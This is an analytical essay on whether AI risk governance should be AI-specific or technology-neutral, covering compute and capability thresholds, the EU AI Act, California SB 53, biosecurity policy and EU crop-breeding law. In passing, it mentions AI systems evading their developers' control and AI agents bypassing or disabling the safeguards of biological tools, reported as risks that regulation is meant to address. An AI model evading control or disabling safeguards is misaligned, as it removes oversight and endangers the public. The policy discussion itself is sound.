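# AI-Specific or Cross-Domain: How Broadly Should AI Risk Governance Be Built?

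## What is the choice between AI-specific and cross-domain rules?

AI risk governance is the set of laws, policies and official standards that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence could cause. Much of it concerns severe harm, such as a deliberate epidemic, an attack on the computers that run a power grid, or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. Governments can write rules against such harm in two broad ways. An *AI-specific rule* applies because a product or activity involves AI, while a *technology-neutral rule* applies to an activity or outcome, whatever technology people use.

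A rule can be both "AI-specific" and "cross-domain", though debate often treats the two as alternatives. "AI-specific" refers to a rule's *trigger*, the fact that brings a legal duty into force, while "cross-domain" refers to how many areas of risk the rule covers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is AI-specific and very broad. The US federal policy on dangerous biological research is neither AI-specific nor cross-domain, since it applies according to what an experiment does to a germ, with or without AI, and covers only biology.

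### Triggers

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, advised legislators not to use the term "AI" to decide which systems a law covers, because the term includes both game-playing programs and systems that diagnose eye disease. He suggested three narrower criteria: how developers build a system, what people use it for, and what it can do.

Rules triggered by how a system is built usually rely on a *compute threshold*, a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Peppin et al., 2025). That threshold was three orders of magnitude lower, or 10^23, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat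 Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit.

A *capability threshold* depends on what a model can do in tests. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 executive order, uses one. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary for developers.

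A rule about how people use AI is still AI-specific, unlike a rule about conduct, which applies whether or not they use AI. The two are easy to confuse, and Dean Ball, a US policy writer, separated them in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. For example, the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons, but it doesn't stop a manager from judging an employee's emotions from their face. The law against fraud applies whether the fraudster uses a chatbot or a telephone.

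A law can also target the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggested placing duties on companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. They were concerned that compute thresholds can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many of the leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year.

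By contrast, California's own expert group cautioned that developer-level thresholds such as headcount could miss important players, and thought training compute might be the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The state then passed *California SB 53* (2025), which uses both kinds of threshold. It covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

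### Breadth

A *domain regime* is the set of rules for one area of risk. A *cross-domain regime* puts severe risks from several areas under one set of rules or one authority. Three areas come up most often in discussions of severe AI risk.

Biology here means creating or releasing, deliberately or accidentally, viruses, bacteria or toxins that could cause mass illness. Cyber means breaking into, disrupting or damaging computer systems, and includes searching for software flaws that make a break-in possible.

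Autonomy has two meanings, which belong to different bodies of law. Military lawyers and diplomats use the word for weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision. Such a weapon may do exactly what its commander intended. AI safety researchers more often mean *loss of control*, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. That could happen with a system that has no connection to weapons.

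The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes biological risks and cyberattacks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. This distinction matters for the choice of rule because criminal law can punish someone who misuses AI, but a malfunction may involve nobody who meant any harm.

SB 53 is written as a cross-domain rule. Its single definition of "catastrophic risk" covers incidents that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

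Crossing trigger with breadth gives a grid, here with one real law or policy in each cell that has one.

| Trigger | One area of risk | Several areas of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Executive Order 14110: lower compute threshold for biological models (rescinded) | EU AI Act: extra duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations |
| Capability | US executive order of June 2026: models with advanced cyber skills (voluntary) | EU AI Act: European Commission's power to designate a model for its capabilities |
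| Use of AI | San Francisco's 2019 ban on police use of facial recognition | EU AI Act: lists of prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Developer | – | California SB 53 (together with compute) |
| Conduct or outcome, with any tool | US policy on high-risk life sciences research (2026) | Product liability law |

The AI Act appears three times because a single statute can combine several triggers. The empty cell is for a law that applies only to large AI developers and covers only one kind of danger. There is no obvious example, although Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American regulators have long supervised banks and insurers as entities.

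Funding can also trigger a rule. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. It denies federal money to research that aims to produce or risks producing any of these outcomes if the consequences for society could be serious. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions that take no federal money to set up equivalent oversight.

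### Kinds of model

A *general-purpose AI model*, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A *specialised model* serves one field, such as protein design. The most powerful general-purpose models have several names, but LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that these are not synonyms. Executive Order 14110 used "dual-use foundation models", the AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and researchers and companies mostly say "frontier models".

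Either kind of model can be *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A developer that keeps the parameters on its own servers can filter requests and cut off a customer, but no developer can do this for copies on other people's machines.

Most of the technology in question is *dual use*, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds software flaws can help an engineer fix them or an attacker exploit them. Export law uses the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses.

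### One request, three routes

A person who wants help making a dangerous biological agent could ask a general chatbot, use a specialised protein-design model, or find a trained biologist who works with ordinary software. Criminal law against biological weapons applies to all three routes because it concerns what people make and intend. The other rules vary considerably by route.

AI-specific rules apply to the company behind the chatbot. If the model is large enough, the AI Act requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act's code of practice lists biological weapons among them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. These duties apply before the person types anything, but they help only if the developer has tested the model well and built safeguards that work when the request comes. The June 2026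 executive order does not apply because it covers only cyber skills. The federal biology policy does not apply either, because a private conversation is not federally funded research.

ESM3, the protein-design model, is a harder case. Its users enter part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. Its treatment under the EU's AI Act depends on whether it counts as general-purpose. Under the test in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model must have used more than 10^23 operations of training compute and be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, which the second part of the test does not mention. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Act does not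 meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, even though one of its annexes mentions biological sequences by name. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* similarly argues that developers of biological models in general could reasonably decide that the Act does not apply to them.

Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of even the smallest version of ESM3, the open-weight one, at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the Commission's threshold. This is probably a mistake. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (unit of training data). For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite, one pass through the data gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. Their figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If so, the version that anyone can download fails to meet the Commission's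 criteria on both compute and language.

California's threshold is about a hundred times even the larger figure, so SB 53 does not apply either. The rescinded Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold for biological models, which would have covered the largest version of ESM3 but probably not the downloadable one.

No AI-specific rule applies to the biologist with ordinary software, but the federal biology policy might. If the biologist's institution receives federal research money, it must check proposed work against the seven outcomes, whatever tools the biologist used to plan it. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new agents, unless that work involves a foreign country, institution or individual on an official list of concern. The policy applies in full once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. It does not cover a biologist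 with private money and no federally funded employer.

All three routes require the same laboratory work, where technology-neutral rules can also apply. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe a "risk chain" that runs from an intention, through an idea and a genetic sequence on a computer, to a living organism and its release. The later steps require biological materials and equipment, so governments can license researchers who handle dangerous agents, and suppliers can screen orders, without knowing whether a plan came from a chatbot or a person.

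The chatbot and protein-model routes are also merging. AI agents, which are models that can carry out multi-step tasks with other software, can now operate biological tools for a user. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of this skill, suggests that leading language models can lower the barriers to protein design by finding information, identifying the right tool and running it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that tests of either alone would miss, and that agents may bypass or disable the tools' safeguards. In such a case, the chatbot's developer may have legal duties while the tool's developer has none.

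Researchers disagree about how much danger each route carries. Qureshi and colleagues judge, subjectively by their own account, that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They also report the opposing view of Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. For general-purpose models, Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 releases because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those test results are a reason for caution, but they do not show that such help had made a weapon feasible.

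### Gaps, evasion and cost

A *coverage gap* is a dangerous activity that no binding rule covers. If Qureshi and colleagues read the Act correctly, releasing a capable protein-design model in Europe without any check for misuse would be an example. A voluntary scheme such as the June 2026 order may reduce a danger, but it does not close a coverage gap because it is not binding.

*Regulatory arbitrage* means changing a product, location, funding source or legal form to fall under weaker rules while doing much the same thing. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which was aimed at one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers used chemicals and radiation instead, producing commercially useful traits through random mutations. The resulting plants may be at least as risky as those the law was meant to control. Similarly, an AI developer could keep a model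 just under a compute threshold, or a laboratory could move an experiment to a privately funded institute.

Broader rules leave fewer gaps but burden more people who pose no threat. A compute threshold low enough to include every worrying protein model could also cover climate models, and a rule for all pathogen research would slow vaccine work. Schuett calls a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases that don't need regulation, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Every cell of the grid involves some of both problems, in amounts that may differ between biology, cyber and autonomy. Governments therefore have to choose the trigger and breadth that catch the most serious risk while keeping the burden acceptable.

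## Should the law target AI or the harm it causes?

Governments faced a similar choice when commerce moved onto the internet in the 1990s. They could write new rules for electronic contracts and signatures, or restate the old rules so that they applied both on paper and online. Many preferred to restate them, and "technology neutrality" became a standard principle of internet policy.

Chris Reed, in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), found three meanings of technology neutrality in use. A law can be indifferent to technology, as the law of fraud is. It can single out one technology but stay neutral among the ways of building it, as a rule for all AI systems would if it applied equally to neural networks and hand-written logic. Or it can be written so that only one existing design complies, but others could be developed to comply. The dispute over AI is mostly about the first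 meaning, indifference. Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), warned that an indifferent law worded abstractly enough to outlast today's devices may be too vague for people to know what they may do.

Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that "technology" is a sensible thing to regulate. In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), she argued that lawmakers should start with the places where a new practice has left existing law uncertain, ill-fitting or obsolete, and fix the law there. The term "technology" is too broad to give lawmakers much guidance. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, define it as any mix of tools, products, processes and techniques that extends what people can do, which includes ploughs as well as chatbots.

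### The case for technology-neutral rules

The argument for neutral rules has four premises:

1. The law's purpose is to prevent harm, and a harm is equally bad whatever tool causes it.
2. A rule tied to one tool misses the same harm done with another tool, and burdens people who use the first one harmlessly.
3. Tools change faster than legislatures amend statutes.
4. Courts and agencies already have rules and expertise for most of the harms in question.

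If all four hold, the law should describe the harmful conduct or outcome and apply to anyone responsible for it. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, similarly advises regulators to understand the problem and its causal pathway, then get managers in industry to interrupt that pathway. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and opposes early statutes aimed at particular technologies. It argues that forecasting is limited and that such statutes have hidden drawbacks: officials enforce them with bias, and the companies they are meant to restrain capture the regulators.

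One objection is that neutral wording postpones hard questions instead of answering them. The US Copyright Act is the usual example. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing* explains that the Act treats old and new technologies alike so that Congress need not keep revising it. Greenberg (2016) challenged that approach in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*. In a 2014 case, the company Aereo had let thousands of subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet, each using a separate tiny antenna. Aereo argued that this involved no "public" performance and so needed no licence. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo because its service closely resembled cable television, but the justices declined to settle what this meant for cloud storage. The neutral wording covered a device Congress had not foreseen, but only after years of litigation, and it left makers of later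 devices unsure how the law would apply to them. *Improving Technology Neutrality* replies that some of the errors Greenberg blames on neutrality come from judges who did not apply it faithfully.

Another objection to the first premise is that a new tool can increase harm so much that a rule written for a rare act no longer fits. A police officer can follow one suspect through a crowd, but a camera network with facial recognition can follow everyone in a city. Someone who shares Bennett Moses's view can answer that the new activity is mass identification, which legislators can restrict without naming a technology. Such a law would also apply to software that recognises people by their walk, but it would be harder to enforce than a ban on a product that police departments buy from a supplier.

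The second premise is also too strong. Wang and colleagues, who favour neutrality, admit in a footnote that over- and under-inclusion come from precise rules rather than from technology-specific ones. A speed limit applies to every make of car, yet it penalises some safe drivers and spares some dangerous ones. A duty on AI developers to take reasonable care would be AI-specific but would set no precise threshold. Wang and colleagues are probably right that technology-specific laws usually contain numbers, but objecting to those numbers doesn't rule out regulating AI specifically.

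### What general-purpose models change

Wang and colleagues base their case for neutrality on how general-purpose models differ from task-specific systems, which developers train to make one kind of prediction. They think a single law can work for task-specific systems. A program that screens tenants and one that scores loan applications both help someone make a decision, so both raise questions of fairness, transparency and accountability. Wang and colleagues find that general-purpose models differ in four ways that undermine the single-law approach.

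The same AI model can write a children's story, draft a contract and debug a program, uses that have no common purpose. The story may be unsuitable for children, the contract may expose a client's secrets, and the code may contain a security flaw. A legislator who wants one rule for the model has to ignore these details and rely mostly on technical properties, such as the model's size or training compute, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues therefore expect model-level rules to apply to a great many products but require little that bears on how any of them causes harm.

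Testing is also less informative for general-purpose models than for single-purpose programs. An evaluator of a loan-scoring program has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and a stock of past loans with known outcomes, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. General-purpose models have no single task, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions whose scores are often only weakly related to performance in real work. Customers then fine-tune and prompt the model in ways the evaluator never tried. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to judge before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm.

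General-purpose models also raise questions in fields of law that task-specific systems seldom affected, including defamation, copyright in a system's output, and chemical and biological weapons. Each field has its own doctrines and experts. Copyright lawyers have tests for telling a derivative work from a copy, while weapons specialists rely on controlling materials and on international oversight. Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI framework would sideline these experts.

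The last difference is in the supply chain. The developer of a task-specific system usually works with the customer and knows the intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model may never meet the firm that fine-tunes it, or the firm that builds the result into an app. Courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not foresee, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes planned over the phone. American product liability law has a rule for suppliers of parts, but it depends on a court still being able to tell the part from the finished product. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would have to work out who changed what.

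These points do not all favour neutral rules. Product liability is itself technology-neutral, and the tangled supply chain makes it hard for courts to apply. A duty placed on the developer in advance avoids some of that difficulty, because nobody has to trace an injury back through three companies. The criticism of testing also applies more strongly to general benchmarks than to tests of specific dangers. A test of whether a model helps novices carry out a particular laboratory procedure has a clear target, even if the model can do many other things.

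#### Looking along the risk chain

Wang and colleagues want regulators to examine the whole risk chain, the sequence from an intention to a harm, not only the part that involves AI. Regulators would first list what makes each stage difficult, such as cost, scarce materials or missing expertise. They would then work out which existing rules depend on those difficulties. Finally, they would ask how AI could remove them. AI might merge several stages into one, find a route that uses uncontrolled materials, or make the work faster and cheaper.

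The results differ even within biology. Rules on access to pathogens and secure laboratories rely on physical obstacles, which Wang and colleagues think will probably remain even if AI spreads biological knowledge widely. Removing sensitive methods from published papers relies on knowledge being scarce, so that policy would become much less effective. Officials who do this exercise learn which existing rules to reinforce, whether or not there is a new law on AI.

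#### Three conditions for technical proxies

Wang and colleagues prefer technology-neutral regulation but accept technical proxies, such as compute thresholds, as a last resort. They set three conditions: technology-neutral regulation must be demonstrably impractical for the risk; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms.

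One requirement for a technology-specific law is that neutral rules be impractical, as with nuclear power. A meltdown does such lasting damage that governments control the materials and the plants themselves. Sexual images of real people that AI generates without consent are an example of a severe harm attributable to the technology. The harm is well documented, immediate and easy to inflict, so a law might require image generators to block such output. Facial recognition is an example of weighing benefits against harms, since supporters of a ban think the danger far exceeds any gain in security.

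Catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control don't fit these conditions well. Wang and colleagues say these dangers call for technology-specific rules in advance, because acting afterwards may be too late. But they also want the harm to be "plausible and evidence-based", and they acknowledge that there is little or no historical data on catastrophic scenarios. If "evidence" means past incidents, no unprecedented catastrophe could qualify. The condition makes more sense if experiments and tests count as evidence, but then Wang and colleagues have to place some trust in the model-level tests they criticise.

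### Europe's modified crops

Wang and colleagues take their main warning about technology-specific law from the legal scholar Dan Burk's account of European farming. In *Perverse Innovation*, Burk (2015) described how strict EU rules and wary consumers had almost closed the market to crops made with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing in chosen genes. By his count, EU authorities had approved one application to plant such crops in two decades. Crops that seed producers mutated with radiation or chemicals, including herbicide-tolerant ones, faced almost no regulation. Some of these had to be withdrawn because they contained raised levels of natural toxins such as cyanide.

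Burk called this "perverse innovation", meaning ingenuity that companies use to avoid a rule. It is also common outside farming. Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a blog post on his later article, gives other examples, including Aereo's antennas and the PT Cruiser, a family car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under US fuel-economy rules. Aereo tried to get around a neutral statute, so neutrality does not prevent such attempts, although it may make them less likely to succeed.

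Burk thought that trying to close every regulatory loophole was probably futile. He looked instead to patent law, where rivals may "invent around" a patent and sometimes create something valuable. Courts limit this with the doctrine of equivalents, under which swapping one part of an invention for a known substitute still infringes the patent. Burk suggested that other regulators could adopt a similar test, tolerating workarounds that are new and useful but refusing those that only exploit a rule's wording.

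In 2018 the EU's highest court held that mutated crops are genetically modified organisms (GMOs), since mutagenesis alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. Burk and Wang and colleagues instead treat these crops as outside the EU rules because nobody used recombinant DNA. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), the older methods are exempt from the EU-wide duties because they have a long safety record. The definition was therefore broad enough to cover these crops, and the gap was a deliberate choice. The exempt methods also predate the 2001 directive that exempts them, so by Burk's own standard, switching to them looks more like using a known substitute than innovating.

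The same ruling applied the full GMO rules to newer, targeted forms of mutagenesis. The judges reasoned that these might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene, and that they produce new varieties far faster than the old methods. Oddly, this meant a breeder needed authorisation to make one precise edit but not to scatter mutations at random with radiation.

French litigation then asked the court how much an old technique could change before it lost its exemption. The case concerned random mutagenesis on plant cells in a dish instead of on whole plants. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023) holds that a modified technique loses the exemption if its new features are liable to produce genetic changes that differ in kind or in rate from those of the established technique. Growing cells in a dish does not by itself meet that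 test, so the plants stayed exempt. The judges were still applying a law about techniques, but they had begun to sort them by their effects.

Legislators have since moved in the same direction. A 2021 European Commission study concluded that the GMO rules were unfit for some newer techniques. Laboratories could not always tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation, so inspectors could not reliably enforce a rule based on how it was made. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) treats a plant made by targeted mutagenesis, or by adding genes from plants it could cross with, as conventional if its changes could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. The criteria include limits on the size and number of changes. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GMO rules. The Parliament's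 announcement, which appears in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes this as a shift towards regulating plants' genetic makeup rather than how breeders made them.

The shift is only partial. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with stay under the old rules, whatever their traits. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides cannot count as conventional, because growing them badly can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying. The regulation's preamble says this danger exists whatever the breeding technique, yet the new restriction applies only to the newer techniques. A herbicide-tolerant plant made with radiation keeps its exemption from the EU rules, so the incentive that Burk described in 2015 remains for one of his own examples.

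The European Commission says the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling that exposed the problem, which is a discouraging timescale for AI. The EU could move towards judging the product because biologists can read a plant's DNA and count the changes, but nobody can count a model's dangerous abilities by reading its parameters. A legislator who wants to regulate what a model is, rather than how its developer built it, has to rely on tests of behaviour, with all the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues describe.

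### The case for AI-specific rules

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI could be so large or so permanent that no later penalty or payment would be a remedy.
2. Safeguards work best before release, while the developer still controls the model.
3. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so governments can supervise them at reasonable cost.
4. Existing agencies are responsible for particular uses of a model, and none is responsible for the model itself.

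On this view, the law should place duties on the developers of the most capable models before anyone suffers harm.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They named three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread quickly to others. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building, and enforcement powers that might include licensing.

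The premises of the 2023 licensing scheme have lasted better than the scheme itself. Later versions mostly impose fewer requirements or attach the duties to something other than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would place them on the company, SB 53 does not require a licence, and the US executive order of June 2026 is voluntary.

#### Acting early

Wang and colleagues themselves give a good argument for early action, which is that technology-specific rules suit cases where the aim is to make something impossible, not just illegal. Open-weight models are the most obvious example because a developer cannot recall them.

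*Law Proofing the Future* objects that legislators who cannot predict a technology are likely to guard against the wrong danger. The best reply is that some duties require less foresight than others. A legislator must predict a great deal before banning a type of model but very little before requiring companies to report their test results, and those reports improve later predictions. The objection is therefore a strong reason to avoid early bans but only a weak reason to avoid early reporting requirements.

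#### A small number of developers

Supervising a dozen AI developers is easier than supervising millions of users. Wang and colleagues attribute the small number of developers to the cost of data and computing, and they cite an estimate that large general-purpose models take about 100 times as much training compute as earlier systems. Developers also keep control of core components, so they have ways to prevent harm that their customers lack.

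The concentration may not last, because as methods improve, smaller companies can match last year's leading models with much less computing. Defenders reply that governments can revise a compute threshold or regulate by company. Neither measure helps once a dangerous capability is cheap enough for thousands of groups to reproduce, so the concentration supports rules only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long.

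#### Harms that cross agencies' remits

A single AI model can give medical advice, write software and explain laboratory methods. A health agency may examine the medical advice and a cybersecurity agency the software, but neither has reason to check whether the model evades its developer's control. If each agency does its own tests, the developer answers similar questions several times, and there may still be no test for whether the model evades control.

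Wang and colleagues fear that a single framework would push specialists aside. That is a fair objection to giving one body every decision, but a weaker objection to a body that tests models and passes its findings to the agencies that already handle medicines or software. Choosing between such arrangements is a separate question from whether the developer should have duties at all.

#### Liability that comes too late

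Liability for damage is the main technology-neutral alternative to rules set in advance, and it gives companies a reason to be careful without telling them how. It works less well for very large harms because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, so liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay for the damage it causes "judgment-proof".

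A legislature could respond by requiring developers to buy insurance, a widely used tool that is not specific to AI. But insurers would have to price an event that has never happened, and they would probably cap their payouts. Compensation also would not reverse a pandemic. Liability remains useful for smaller harms, where the company can pay and a court can identify the cause.

### Anton Leicht's case against piecemeal rules

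People who want AI-specific rules still disagree about what those rules should target. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, opposes governing AI through many separate rules for particular products and risks. He argues that each interest group sees only the part of AI that affects it, so anti-fraud campaigners focus on scams, biosecurity specialists on pathogens, and unions on jobs. Each can win a restriction, but nobody in the process defends the benefits lost to all the restrictions combined. He blames this pattern for the most burdensome parts of the EU AI Act, which can subject one system to general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once.

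His argument about trade-offs starts from the fact that useful and harmful abilities are hard to separate. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children also make it a good instructor for criminals. A product regulator asks whether the harm is acceptable, and a court does not excuse a company for one injury just because its product helped many others.

This criticism of product law goes too far. Medicines regulators routinely weigh benefits against side effects, and American courts often weigh a product's usefulness against its dangers when they decide whether its design is defective. But neither weighs a gain in education against a loss in biosecurity, so Leicht's argument holds for trade-offs of that kind.

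He also argues that as AI agents act with less direction, or for several people at once, it becomes harder to say whose instrument they are, and so who is to blame. He adds that product rules generally begin when a company offers something to customers, so they miss models that a developer uses only inside the company, where a loss of control could also happen. A rule triggered by harm does no better here, because it applies only after the harm has happened.

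Leicht wants governments to regulate the inputs to AI: the companies that build it, and control of data, computing power and models. He openly accepts that this would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that narrower rules might have prevented.

Leicht's view that harm is a poor basis for governing AI conflicts directly with the advice of Wang and colleagues, who regard computing power as a poor proxy for harm. Wang and colleagues are more convincing about harms such as discrimination by a hiring program, which depends on the employer, the applicants and the job. A regulator learns almost nothing about that from the size of the model. Leicht is more convincing about whether thieves can steal a model or a company rushes one out under pressure from a rival. Those risks depend on the developer, so rules for employers cannot address them.

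### Resilience

A third position puts less weight on controlling models and more on preparing society for what people may do with them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions about AI by whether a person takes seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. People who take only the power seriously expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company leaders in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow the technology for the same reason. People who take only the obstacles seriously defend existing professions and rules as they stand. The "missing quadrant" is the group that takes both seriously.

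They expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If so, aligning models with human intentions and keeping them out of the wrong hands cannot be the only defences. They favour a broad set of protections and want resilience, which they call the most neglected of these, to become central. Resilience could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks and repairing software quickly. These measures are technology-neutral in effect because they also work against attackers who don't use AI.

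The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with transformative but "normal" technologies such as electricity. A 2026 forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the comparison understates the changes superintelligent AI may bring. A defence designed for human attackers with better tools might not hold against a system more capable than the defenders. Kapoor and colleagues now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, but the team also reports rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check.

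The position also has an internal difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues hold that people and organisations change slowly, and that this delays AI's effects. But hospitals, water companies and health ministries are organisations too, so their defences will improve slowly, while an attacker with a capable model may face fewer organisational delays. The best answer draws on their remark that slowing change can provide valuable time. Duties on leading developers could delay the spread of a dangerous capability while defences catch up, and the two policies would then offset each other's weaknesses.

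### Facts and values

Researchers can measure how long such a delay would last for each capability, as the time between the first company reaching it and the first freely available copy. Anderljung and colleagues treated the rapid spread of capabilities as a reason to regulate developers early, while Kapoor and colleagues treat continued wide availability as a reason to look beyond the models. Both could be right, depending on the length of the delay. Six months might be enough to repair the most important software flaws, but it would not be enough to build vaccine factories. The measurements may favour placing duties on developers to address cyber risks, and building physical defences to address biological ones.

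Researchers can also check whether model-level tests predict harm. Trials can do this for a single task by comparing people who work with a model to people who work without one, and incident records can show whether people later misused the models that had worrying test results. If the tests predicted harm poorly, the argument most weakened would be Anderljung and colleagues' case for standards that depend on testing, while accurate predictions would remove much of the reason for calling model-level rules shallow.

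Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Two people could agree that a rule would prevent one catastrophe in a thousand years and delay a useful medicine by six months, and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Leicht is willing to accept some preventable crimes and lost jobs for much larger benefits, but the people who lose their savings to a scam may not share in those benefits. People also disagree about the value of existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, whereas a professional body might think some of what it preserves is worth keeping even if that slows progress.

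Where to place the burden of proof is also a question of values. The European court applied the precautionary principle to new breeding techniques, so the possibility of risks like those of older GMOs was enough to keep the rules in place until the law changed. *Law Proofing the Future* starts from the opposite presumption, that legislators should hold back. Wang and colleagues lean the same way when they require proof that neutral rules are impractical before a government uses a technical proxy. Someone more afraid of irreversible harm could reverse that condition and require proof that neutral rules are enough before a government forgoes AI-specific ones.

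## Can a legal duty be triggered by what a system can do?

A duty to prevent harm needs a trigger that officials can observe before the harm happens. A dangerous ability is an attractive trigger, and the US executive order of June 2026 already uses one for cyber skills, although participation is voluntary. The difficulty is proving that a model has or lacks the ability. Legislators can also use three older techniques: listing dangerous items, setting a numerical threshold for something that usually accompanies the danger, and making the duty depend on what somebody intends to do.

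| Technique | What officials do | Example | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Name the items, then check whether someone holds one | US list of dangerous germs and toxins | A new item is missing from the list |
| Measurable proxy | Set a number, then compare a measurement with it | 10^26 training operations | The number stops tracking the danger |
| Capability test | Name an ability, choose tasks that represent it, run the model and compare the score with a set level | Companies' safety frameworks | A weak test misses the ability |
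| Purpose test | Ask what the holder intends, and check whether the type and amount fit | Chemical Weapons Convention | The holder means no harm |

### Lists of controlled items

Rules based on lists are the easiest to follow. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, American officials list dangerous germs and toxins, and a laboratory that wants to hold one must register and accept security checks. Beyond that programme, the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

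The drawback of a list is that it can only include items somebody has already identified. AI design tools may produce new DNA sequences, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned, according to the Congressional Research Service, that current screening tools might not detect them. A list of dangerous AI models would go out of date even faster, because officials would have to add each new release and each fine-tuned version of an open-weight model.

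### The general purpose criterion

The treaties against chemical and biological weapons avoid this problem by defining a weapon mainly by its purpose, an approach lawyers call the *general purpose criterion*. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A few grams of nerve agent are consistent with testing gas masks, but a warehouse full of it is not, so inspectors can use the quantity as evidence of intent.

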